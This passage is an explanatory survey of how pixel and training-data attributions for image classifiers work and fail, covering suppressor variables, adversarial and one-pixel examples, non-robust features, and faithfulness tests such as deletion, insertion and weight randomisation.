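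The predictions get worse as more images are removed, for the same reason that the estimate of 1.25 was off. MAGIC also needs a smooth training procedure, in which small changes in emphasis have predictable effects, and standard procedures often need adjusting first. Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the network once. On CIFAR-10 that is about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, which is practical for explaining a single puzzling label but too slow for ten thousand.

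Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation by running the backward calculation on a few weighted mixtures of many queries, from which they estimate the influence of every training image on every query. Their programs outperform the alternatives with the same amount of computation, but the scores are again estimates when there are fewer runs than queries.

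Scores that are accurate for single images can still mislead about groups. The standard calculation adds the scores, which over-counts near-duplicates, as Tailor and colleagues note. Ten almost identical photographs of a baseball may all rank highly, although the tenth adds little to the other nine.

### Which pixels of which training images

A list of training images leaves the reader to guess what in them mattered. Bacha and George's method, training feature attribution, calculates a heat map for the training image instead of the query. It starts from the cosine S and takes its slope with respect to each pixel value of the training image:

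Mᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

A large value means that changing the pixel would make the training image noticeably more or less helpful for the query. The map depends on the query, so for a training photograph of a person with a dog, it highlights the person when the query shows a person and the dog when the query shows a dog. Koh and Liang had already derived a similar formula in 2017. They used it mainly to tamper with training images, but said it could also identify the features responsible for a prediction.

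Bacha and George first work through a case with two pixels, in which they can divide a prediction exactly. The true rule is y = x₁ + x₂. In every training image but one, the second pixel is black, so the image is (x₁, 0) with the label x₁. The exception is (0, c), with the label c. They fit a linear rule by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty of strength λ on large weights. The second weight comes out as

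w₂ = c² / (c² + λ)

With c = 2 and λ = 1, w₂ is 0.8. For the query (0, 3), the rule predicts 2.4. The true answer is 3, and the prediction is lower because of the penalty.

With ridge regression, this prediction can be written as a sum over training images and pixels. Each term is the image's label, times the pixel's value, times a factor that depends on the query. Here the factor is 0 for the first pixel and 3/(c² + λ) = 0.6 for the second. The ordinary images contribute nothing because their second pixel is black. The exceptional image contributes 2 × 2 × 0.6 = 2.4 through its second pixel, which is the entire prediction. Retraining without that image would confirm this, because w₂ and therefore the prediction would be 0.

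This case is unusually easy because only one training image contains information about the second pixel. In a real network, thousands of images contribute to the same weights. The method for networks also uses slopes of a similarity score, which don't add up to the prediction.

### Testing the maps on CIFAR-10

To test whether the maps pick the right pixels, Bacha and George trained a small network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images and set the rest aside. For each of 50 test images, they chose the 20 set-aside images with the highest cosine, which made 1,000 pairs. In each pair, they kept only the highest-ranked pixels of the set-aside image, replaced the others with the dataset average, and trained the network on the result for one step. They then compared the change in the test image's loss with the change when they kept the same number of random pixels instead.

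| Pixels kept | Change in loss, random pixels | Change in loss, top pixels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 | −0.073 (−0.116 to −0.030) |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 | −0.161 (−0.215 to −0.108) |
| 50% | −0.009 | −0.066 | −0.058 (−0.100 to −0.015) |
| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 | −0.021 (−0.057 to +0.016) |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

The top pixels did better than random pixels up to 60%, so the maps contain real information about which pixels matter. At 70% there was no clear gap, as expected when both versions keep most of the image. However, about half of the largest gap, 0.161 at 20%, arose because the random pixels made the loss worse. The top 20% of pixels lowered the loss by only about a third as much as the complete image did.

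The network had also never trained on the set-aside images. The experiment therefore tests whether the network would learn something useful for the query from the highlighted pixels. It doesn't show that the network learned what it already knew from such pixels, which would take full retraining with altered images to test.

### A red square that isn't in the photograph

The best argument for looking at training pixels comes from an experiment by Bacha and George. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep and left the images of cows alone. A network fine-tuned on these images learned to use the square as a sign of sheep, and it often labelled ordinary photographs of sheep without the square "cow".

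On one of these misclassified photographs, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep. A viewer would conclude that the animal's appearance led the network to label it a cow. The real cause was the missing square, and it is not obvious how a heat map could show something that isn't in the photograph. The cosine method returned training images of sheep with the square, and the heat maps on those images highlighted the square.

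In principle, a method with a baseline could have revealed this. If the baseline were a training image with the square, the corner would differ between the two images and could receive a negative contribution to the score for "sheep". But only someone who already suspected the square would think to choose that baseline.

The evidence from the sheep consists of examples, but Bacha and George took measurements. They trained networks to recognise dogs, ships and cars, with a coloured patch on between 0% and 100% of the dog images. As the share of patched dog images rose, the networks misclassified more patched ships as dogs, and more of the highest-ranked training pixels fell inside the patch. However, they used only five query images for each share, and those images contained the patch, so an ordinary heat map might also have revealed it.

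### A weight is not a correlation

The network used the red square because it correlated strongly with the label "sheep". But a pixel can have a large weight without any correlation with the label, so a large weight does not always mean that the pixel often went with the label in training.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give an example with two inputs, which can stand for two pixels. Let the label be 1 for "baseball" and −1 for anything else. Background light falls on both pixels, but only the first also carries the label:

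pixel 1 = label + background
pixel 2 = background

The background is equally bright, on average, for both labels, so pixel 2 alone cannot distinguish them. Pixel 1 alone is unreliable because a high value may just mean a bright background. Subtracting pixel 2 from pixel 1 gives the label exactly, so the best rule gives pixel 1 a weight of 1 and pixel 2 a weight of −1. A pixel like pixel 2, which carries no information about the label by itself but helps to cancel noise in another pixel, is called a suppressor.

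With a black baseline, each pixel's contribution is its weight times its value:

| Label | Background | Contribution of pixel 1 | Contribution of pixel 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 4 | −5 | −1 |

Pixel 2 contributes −2 whenever the background is 2, whether or not the image shows a baseball. But somebody who sees only the first row, as a heat map with one red pixel and one blue, would naturally and wrongly conclude that brightness at pixel 2 is evidence against a baseball, perhaps because the baseballs in the training images had dark surroundings. An expert who knows that the background is irrelevant might even reject the rule for relying on it, although the rule never makes a mistake.

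If the photographer dims the background light, the score stays at 1 because both pixels fall by the same amount. The score rises from 1 to 3 if someone instead edits the image to make pixel 2 black and leaves pixel 1 unchanged.

Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all correctly give 3 and −2 here, so switching between them doesn't help. Wilming and colleagues also show that a common test of faithfulness, which deletes inputs and measures how much worse the predictions get, assigns importance to the suppressor. Such a test can't detect the misreading, because the rule does depend on pixel 2.

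The covariance between each pixel and the score does reflect the correlations. In this example, it is 1 for pixel 1 and 0 for pixel 2. Wilming and colleagues describe it as a way to interpret linear rules. However, it describes the whole dataset and doesn't explain how the rule computed one image's score.

Many things in photographs could be suppressors. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) mentions lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the thing to be labelled. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) suggests a watermark that overlaps the object, which the best network would detect and subtract.

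Haufe and colleagues conclude that an attribution method should give a non-zero number only to inputs statistically associated with the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had argued for the same requirement. It would prevent the misreading of the −2, but it is too strict for many questions about images. Suppose the label depends on whether two pixels match, and each pixel is independently black or white with equal probability. Neither pixel alone is associated with the label, so both would get 0, even though together they determine it. A developer who wants to know what happens if pixel 2 fails also needs to know that the rule depends on that pixel.

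Pixel 2 gets its weight from its correlation with pixel 1, so "because of correlations in the training data" is true of it only in a roundabout sense. A reader who took the phrase to mean that pixel 2 correlates with the label could find the mistake by checking the training images, where pixel 2 is just as bright without a baseball as with one. But the three most influential images would be too few to show this, since it takes many images to see that two things are unrelated.

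## Why tiny pixel differences can change the label

In the invented answer about the baseball, the average pixel contributed about 0.00015 points. Contributions this small can still determine a label because there are so many of them.

### Many small contributions

Take a linear classifier that chooses between "baseball" and "golf ball". Subtracting the score for "golf ball" from the score for "baseball" gives the lead of "baseball", which is also a linear score, with one weight for each of the 150,528 pixel values. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1 and the average absolute weight is 0.01. Someone now raises every value that has a positive weight by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, and lowers every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. The lead grows by

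150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

The odds of "baseball" against the other label are e to the power of its lead, so raising the lead by 5.9 points multiplies those odds by e^5.9, or about 365. A change that moves the lead from −3 to 2.9 raises the probability of "baseball" from 5% to 95%, although each pixel adds only about 0.0001 points to the lead.

*Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* gives an example with ten numbers. Shifting each by 0.5 raises the score from −3 to 2 and the probability from 5% to 88%. With ten numbers the shifts have to be fairly large, but with 150,528 they can be too small to see. The post follows an argument by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues that deep networks have the same weakness because they consist largely of linear steps. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to get a wrong label.

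Tiny changes have to be coordinated to change the label. If all the weights are the same size and each value moves up or down by 1/255 at random, most of the effects cancel and the lead typically changes by only 0.015. A classifier can therefore label an image correctly despite ordinary camera noise and still mislabel it after a coordinated change of the same size.

Explaining the new label by one pixel would be almost useless here. Restoring that pixel to its old value would lower the new label's lead by 0.0001, which would not change the label back. With equal weights, changing it back to "golf ball" would require restoring any 24,700 or so of the 50,176 pixels. The accurate explanation is that almost every pixel changed slightly in the direction of its weight, which is much what the commenter said about the baseball in 2015.

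A heat map with a black baseline doesn't help either. A mid-grey value with a weight of 0.01 contributes 0.005 points, and the change alters that contribution by less than 1%. The maps for the original and the altered photograph would look the same, even though the labels differ.

### When one pixel is enough

Turning one pixel from black to white in this linear classifier would change the lead by only 0.03 on average. But Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) reported in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* that altering a single pixel could change the label real networks gave to many images. They used an evolutionary search over positions and colours, which needed only the network's output probabilities.

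They tested three networks on the CIFAR-10 collection. The rates that people usually quote come from a version of the collection on the competition website Kaggle, which contains blurred, rotated and otherwise degraded images. That test also included images that the networks had already got wrong. The rates were much lower on the original photographs, where Su and colleagues used only images with correct labels to begin with:

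| Network | Kaggle version | Original, correctly labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 68.71% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 31.40% |

They also tested 150 larger photographs on AlexNet, a network from 2012, and changed the label of 16.04%. The network gave the new label an average probability of only 22.91%.

These changes are tiny in area, but the chosen pixel's values differed from the original by an average of 123 to 158 levels out of 255 in each colour, so a person who looked closely could often have seen the change. CIFAR-10 images also have only 1,024 pixels, so one pixel is about fifty times as large a share of the image as in the baseball photograph.

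Su and colleagues changed only one pixel, so they argued that adding up small effects might not be necessary to explain why networks are so sensitive. Their results show that summation can't be the only cause. Another may be that many images lie close to the boundary between two labels. For example, the label "cat" changed to "dog" far more easily than to "automobile". A deep network can also magnify a difference from layer to layer. If each of 20 layers multiplied the difference by 1.5, it would end up about 3,300 times as large.

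Later researchers looked at which pixels have this effect. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) examined 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. An image of a 2 had one pixel that could change the label, while an image of a 7 had 47. The search also found pairs of pixels that could change the label only together. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) points out that a network may be vulnerable to one-pixel changes but not to faint changes spread over the image, or the other way round. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) cites work on pathology images, facial expressions and high-resolution images, as well as on ways to detect such changes. The success rates from 2017 are for small or old networks, however, and may not apply to current ones.

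In these cases, the changed pixel is the reason the altered image and the original got different labels, because the images differ nowhere else. Any complete method that uses the original as its baseline must therefore attribute the whole difference in score to that pixel. But that pixel alone doesn't explain why the original was labelled "dog", which depended on the other pixels too. For the 7, an explanation that named one sensitive pixel would leave out 46 others.

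### Patterns that people can't see

The arithmetic shows that small changes can add up, but not why a network would have weights that make this so easy. One explanation is that faint patterns do predict the label.

Suppose that pixel values average 0.001 above mid-grey in photographs of baseballs and 0.001 below it in other photographs, a difference from mid-grey of only a quarter of the smallest step in an image file. Each value also varies randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a single value is almost no help in choosing the label. But the average of all 150,528 values gives the right label for all but about one image in 19,000, because the random variation nearly cancels out. If someone darkens every value in a baseball photograph by 1/255, the average falls from 0.001 above mid-grey to 0.003 below it, which indicates the wrong label. Real pixel values don't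 vary independently, but the example shows that a pattern can be invisible, highly predictive and easy to reverse.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call such patterns non-robust features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With a label y of 1 or −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over the data. It is robust if the average stays positive even after the most damaging change δ that the rules allow:

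E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0

In the example, the first average is 0.001 and the second is about −0.003, so the feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it.

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image very slightly so that a trained network gave it a wrong label, then relabeled the image with that wrong label. To a person, the resulting collection looks like the original photographs with wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

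When the wrong labels were chosen at random, the new network got 63.3% of the ordinary test images right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a stricter version, each class was given the label of one particular other class, so that all the dogs were labelled "frog", for instance. A network that learned what dogs look like from this collection would call every real dog a frog. The new network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned much of what it knew from the faint alterations.

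The same features would explain why an alteration made for one network often works on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the relabelled images. The types that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original alterations.

A faithful explanation has to include the patterns the classifier uses, even those people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods which make heat maps look sensible may hide these patterns. They think the network has to be trained differently for explanations to be both faithful and meaningful.

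### Are the patterns real?

Several researchers disputed this account. Wallace (2019) showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the experiment works without altering the images. He trained a network briefly, until it got 63.1% of the test images right, and used it to label the training images. He kept the 18,768 images that it labelled wrongly and trained a new network on them with those wrong labels. The new network got 49.7% of the test images right. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels pass on information about the network that produced them.

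In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that something passes from one network to the other, but said that it consists of useful features. For example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network can learn the association from that mistake. This answers the charge that the patterns are unreal, since they work on new photographs. But Wallace's result shows that learning from wrong labels does not prove the patterns are invisible, because a green background is easy to see. The version of the experiment that turns all dogs into frogs is better evidence that they are invisible.

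Nakkiran (2019) objected in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that some alterations exploit defects of one classifier and have nothing to do with the data. He made alterations that did not work on other networks, and a new network could not learn to classify from them. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this. They had claimed only that useful features cause some adversarial examples.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how useful non-robust features are. They compared normal training on labels with three methods that learn from unlabelled images, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, robust features alone kept at least 79% of the performance that each method reached with complete images, while non-robust features alone kept as little as 31%. Li and colleagues therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts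 that suit one way of training. This is a good reason not to treat them as fundamental properties of dogs or frogs, but a classifier trained on labels can still depend on them.

The patterns may also be less strange than they look. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon propose in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

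The most direct recent evidence comes from Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), who repeated the relabelling experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed exchange of classes. To measure how often an alteration exploits a pattern in the data and how often a quirk of one network, they then trained four more copies of the network from different random starting weights. If an altered image also changes the copies' outputs, the alteration probably exploits a pattern they all learned from the data.

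The table below shows the results for an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the share of successful alterations that moved the copies' output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between real images with the two labels.

| Largest change per value | Accuracy | Alterations with almost no effect on the copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | |
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
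| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

So Nakkiran's objection holds for most of the faintest alterations, and the account of Ilyas and colleagues fits better as the alterations get stronger. Correlations in the training data are a poor explanation for many of the label changes caused by the faintest alterations, since another network trained on the same images wouldn't have made the same mistake.

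Adversarial training, which means training on altered images with their correct labels, makes a network much more robust. Crawford and colleagues report that it raised accuracy under changes of up to 3/255 from 3.7% to 83.2%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.1% to 87.8%. Removing the non-robust features from the training images works less well. Ilyas and colleagues had found that ordinary training on these filtered images makes a network more robust. But in the 2026 experiments, a network trained this way classified only 2.0% of images correctly under changes of up to 8/255, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training, apparently because it had built new non-robust features out of the robust ones.

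These experiments show that the problem persists in a standard type of network, but they cover only ResNets on small photographs and house numbers. The percentages may be quite different for the largest current image models.

### Confident labels from 51 pixels

Adversarial examples have been altered by a person or program, but *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem in unaltered pixels. Their program hides an image's pixels one at a time, each time choosing the pixel whose removal least reduces the network's confidence. For CIFAR-10 images, they stopped when 5% of the pixels, or about 51, were left and a uniform colour had replaced the rest.

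Networks trained on complete images labelled these remnants almost as accurately as the full photographs. One ResNet-18 labelled 94.8% of the remnants correctly, while such networks averaged 95.2% on complete images. On average, the networks were slightly more confident about the remnants. Four people shown remnants of 100 images named the right class for 19.2%, compared with roughly 94% for people shown the full images. When the 5% of pixels kept was chosen at random, the networks did no better than guessing.

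A mostly blank image is unlike the training images, so the network's confidence in its label might be meaningless. To check, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the 51 pixels kept from each training image. These networks correctly labeled between 92.5% and 95.0% of the test images reduced in the same way, which suggests that 51 pixels contain enough information to predict the label.

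The test has a weakness similar to the one Wallace identified. A network that had seen the whole image helped choose the pixels, so their positions may reveal its answer. Networks trained and tested on randomly chosen pixels, which avoid this problem, got 50% to 54% right, about five times as good as guessing. This suggests that the pixels do contain a large part of the information, but the figures above 90% may be partly due to how the pixels were chosen.

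On larger photographs, the network Inception v3 needed an average of only 9% of the pixels to be at least 90% confident. For a pizza, these pixels were mainly on the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they included sky. The network may still use the pizza itself, because more than one set of pixels can be enough for a label, and which set is found depends partly on the search method. Carter and colleagues found that one cluster of pixels along the bottom edge of CIFAR-10 images came from the way their program broke ties.

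The set of pixels that is enough for a label also differs between networks. One ResNet-18 labelled images reduced to such sets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet-18, trained on the same photographs, labelled the same reduced images with only 25.8% accuracy. An explanation such as "these 51 pixels were enough" can therefore be true of one network and false of another with the same design and training photographs. Averaging the scores of several networks increased the number of pixels needed, as did training and testing with a random fifth of the pixels missing. Carter and colleagues consider larger sets a good sign, because people classified images more accurately when more pixels were left.

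### Why the smallest edit is rarely meaningful

Another way to explain a decision is to give the smallest change that would have reversed it, which is called a counterfactual explanation. This works well for a loan. A bank can say that it refused an application because the income was £30,000 and would have accepted it at £45,000. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2021) discusses why the same idea fails for images. In practice, the smallest edit that removes the label "bird" is an adversarial example, with faint changes all over the picture rather than a clear change to the bird.

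Suppose the linear classifier puts "golf ball" ahead by 3 points, all its weights have size 0.01, and the size of an edit is the sum of the squared changes. The smallest edit that brings the two labels level changes every one of the 150,528 values by 0.002, about half a brightness level, and has size 0.6. If only the 1,000 pixels that show the ball may change, each of their values has to change by 0.1, about 25 levels, and the edit has size 30. The meaningful edit counts as fifty times larger because squaring gives a few large changes much more weight than many small ones. Measuring size by the number of altered pixels doesn't solve the problem, because the smallest edit can then be a single odd pixel like those Su and colleagues found.

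In deep networks, the magnification from layer to layer makes things worse, because the search for a small edit will find whatever the network magnifies most. Elliott and colleagues therefore penalise edits that greatly change the network's intermediate results. They minimise

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σ ‖Cₗ(x′) − Cₗ(x)‖² + λ ‖x′ − x‖²

Here x is the original image and x′ the edited one. M is the original label's score minus the highest score of any other label, and T is a negative target for M, so the first term favours edits that change the label. The middle term adds up the changes in the outputs Cₗ of the chosen layers, and the last term keeps the pixel changes small. The numbers λ and λ′ set the strength of these two penalties.

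As Elliott and colleagues included more layers in the penalty, the edits became more compact and moved onto the object. The measured improvement was smaller than it looks in the pictures. They blurred the edits into heat maps and checked whether the brightest point fell on the labelled object. It did in 83.4% of cases without the middle-layer term and in at most 85.1% with it. With resized images, the figures were 87.1% and 90.8%. So even the ordinary smallest edit, once blurred, usually marks roughly the right place.

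An edit that changes only the object's pixels can still misrepresent how the classifier chose its label, for instance if the classifier recognises pizzas partly by the plate. The penalty deliberately excludes faint, scattered edits, but they can still change the label, and a developer who wants to know how easily the classifier fails needs to see them.

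## How accurate pixel attributions are

In the invented answer about the baseball, the pixel in row 96, column 110 contributed 0.0021 points to the score. That number is accurate in one sense if the program correctly followed the method's definition. But readers will probably also expect to use it to predict how the score changes when the pixel changes, or to find out something the network learned, such as that red stitching is a sign of a baseball. A correctly calculated number may not let them do either.

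A correct attribution can fail to predict what happens when a pixel is blacked out, as the earlier example score x₁ · x₂² shows. When both pixels are white, blacking out either one or both lowers the score by 1 point. No pair of contributions can predict all three losses by addition, because each would have to be 1 and their sum would also have to be 1. Integrated gradients correctly give 1/3 for the first pixel and 2/3 for the second, but using the 1/3 to predict the loss from blacking out the first pixel would give an error of 2/3 of a point.

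An attribution can also correctly predict how the score will change and still mislead readers about what the classifier learned. In the background-light example, pixel 2 contributed −2, and the score did rise by 2 when pixel 2 went black. But pixel 2 was a suppressor, so its brightness had no connection with the label.

### Deleting and restoring pixels

Researchers usually test the predictions by deleting pixels in the order of their attributions, highest first, and recording the label's score or probability after each step. If the map has found the pixels that matter, the probability should fall quickly. The area under the resulting curve gives one number, and lower is better. Here are invented results for two maps of the same photograph:

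| Pixels deleted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

The insertion test runs the other way. It starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good map makes the score rise quickly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes the result as an average:

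Insertion = E[s(xˢ)]

S is the set of pixels restored so far, xˢ is the image with those pixels from the photograph and the rest from the blurred copy, and s is the score for the original label.

Both tests use only how the pixels rank by attribution. Multiplying every attribution by ten would not change the results, so neither test can be used to check whether the 0.0021 should have been 0.021.

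The details also vary a lot. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) deletes the least relevant pixels first, so a higher area is better. It fills the gaps with the average colour and stops at 90%. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) replaces 1.8% of the pixels at a time with a heavily blurred version. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study with breast scans, the results of such tests depend on how finely they divide the image, what replaces the deleted parts, and whether they track the predicted label or the correct one.

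The replacement for deleted pixels matters because the network was not trained on photographs with thousands of black specks. The probability may fall because of the specks rather than the missing information. Conversely, if a map traces a greyhound perfectly, deleting the highlighted pixels leaves a black silhouette that the network may still classify as a greyhound, so an excellent map could get a poor result.

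One remedy is to retrain the network on images with the pixels missing, so that it learns to handle the gaps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that does this, in which several attribution methods did about as well as a random order. But the retrained network isn't the one to be explained, and it can learn to get the same information from other pixels. Another remedy, called ROAD, keeps the original network and fills each gap with a mixture of the neighbouring pixels plus some noise. This makes the gaps less conspicuous, although a filled-in pixel may be close to its old value if its neighbours are still there.

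Even a perfect result would leave some doubt about how the network labelled the original image. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that the insertion test shows only that the restored pixels are enough to produce the label. The network may compute the label from them differently than it did from the complete photograph. Neither test detects suppressors like the one in the background-light example.

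### Randomising the weights

If a map stays the same after someone erases everything the network learned, it can't show what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once, one layer after another or in a single layer, and comparing the maps before and after. For a linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of weights, so a gradient map has to change when the weights do. A second test compared the maps of a network trained on the correct labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels.

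*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts that only two of the methods fully passed. For a handwritten 0, most methods gave very similar maps whether the network had been trained on correct labels or random ones. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, as one of the methods that failed. Its maps barely depended on the network's weights.

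The formula for integrated gradients suggests how a map can look right whether or not the model has been trained. With a black baseline, the black background of a handwritten digit always gets a score of zero, and only the white strokes can get any other score. The digit's outline therefore appears on the map even if the slopes are random. The severity of this problem depends partly on how one compares the maps, because in some cases maps from trained and untrained models looked alike to a person but differed on a numerical measure.

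*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test's outcome depends on the images and the task. If a picture contains only one object, networks with very different weights may all respond mainly to that object, and similar maps would then be correct. The researchers therefore used pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test by highlighting the right object for each network, and the ordinary gradient passed too.

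So failing the 2018 test doesn't prove a method useless, and passing it is only weak evidence that a method works. A program that coloured pixels at random, using the network's weights to seed the random number generator, would pass without explaining anything, because its maps would change completely when the weights did.

### Why complete attributions can fail to predict

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, study what attributions allow us to infer about a network's behaviour near an image. Their theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of single-pixel functions, each pixel gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular family of programs for estimating Shapley values, have both properties.

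The theorems also assume that the classifier can be any member of a fairly rich class of functions, which includes functions made of several straight pieces, and that the baseline does not lie entirely in the immediate neighbourhood of the image. Neural networks easily satisfy the first assumption, and a black baseline normally satisfies the second because it is far from a photograph.

One pixel is enough to see the idea. Let its brightness be 0.5 in the image and 0 in the baseline, and consider three possible scores:

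| Score function | At 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.5 (the image) | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Rise, then fall | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rise, then level | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Completeness requires the attribution to be 1 in every row, since that is the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. But making the pixel slightly brighter raises the score in the top row, lowers it in the middle row and leaves it unchanged in the bottom row.

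If an image's score is the sum of one such function for each pixel, linearity and completeness determine each pixel's attribution from the values of its function at the two endpoints. Replacing one pixel's steadily rising function with one that rises and then falls would therefore leave the whole map the same, as long as the endpoint values didn't change.

Suppose a person looks at the map and guesses whether brightening the pixel will raise the score. The map is the same for both functions, so a person who guesses "yes" 80% of the time for the steady rise does the same for the rise and fall. They are right 80% of the time for one function and 20% for the other, which is no better on average than tossing a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove such results for several tasks, including checking whether the classifier relies on an irrelevant feature and advising a person what to change to get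 a different decision.

The theorems don't cover every case. A linear classifier's score can't reverse direction between the baseline and the image, so its attributions do predict the direction of change. The gradient isn't complete in general, and it correctly gives slopes of 2, −2 and 0 for the three functions, although these are reliable only for tiny changes. Someone who wants to know the score at 0.6 can set the pixel to 0.6 and run the classifier. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing it with repeated runs like this. They find that this can work better than more complicated methods.

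The theorems show only what can happen. A real network's output may bend less than the functions in these examples, in which case a positive attribution would usually indicate the right direction. This has to be checked for each network, though, and in experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues on image pixels, attributions did little better than chance. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to separate inputs fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, while attributions to groups of inputs can succeed.

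### The watermark on the cats and dogs

The best-known evidence that attributions reveal what a network learned comes from a 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues. They examined a classifier of horses and cars with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the classifier's score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, back to the pixels. The map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class, which suggested that LRP had exposed a shortcut.

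Clark and colleagues tested whether pixel attributions would highlight a watermark even when it did not help predict the label. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 pixels wide and high, and made three versions of the collection. In the confounded version, the watermark, a translucent white logo with text, appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the label. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five random divisions of the images and five sets of starting weights.

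The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a network rates a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Training images | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded images had clearly learned to use the watermark, because they did much worse once it stopped indicating a dog. The balanced networks did equally well in every test. If attributions show what a network learned, the watermark should matter much more on the confounded networks' maps than on the balanced networks' maps.

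Clark and colleagues ran every network on the same test images with and without the watermark. They used five attribution methods: integrated gradients, two variants of LRP, deconvolution (which sends only positive signals back through the network) and Gradient SHAP (which estimates Shapley values from gradients). For each map, they divided the average absolute attribution inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it, no matter which images the network was trained on.

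They then calculated R², the share of the variation in this ratio that a given factor explains:

| Method | Watermark visible in the test image or not | Trained on confounded or balanced images |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% |

The ratio was consistently a little higher for the confounded networks, but the difference was far too small to identify a confounded network from its maps. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all, also assigned more importance to the area when the watermark was visible, with an R² of 39%. Lapuschkin and colleagues may well have been right about their classifier, but a bright watermark on the map was weak evidence for their conclusion, and the fact that the watermark was correlated with one of the classes was stronger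 evidence.

Training did have some effect. The watermark received the highest importance in networks trained without watermarked images, and when Clark and colleagues included these networks, the choice of training images explained between 8% and 31% of the variation. A reader who assumed that the networks with the brightest watermark relied on it most would therefore have picked the wrong ones.

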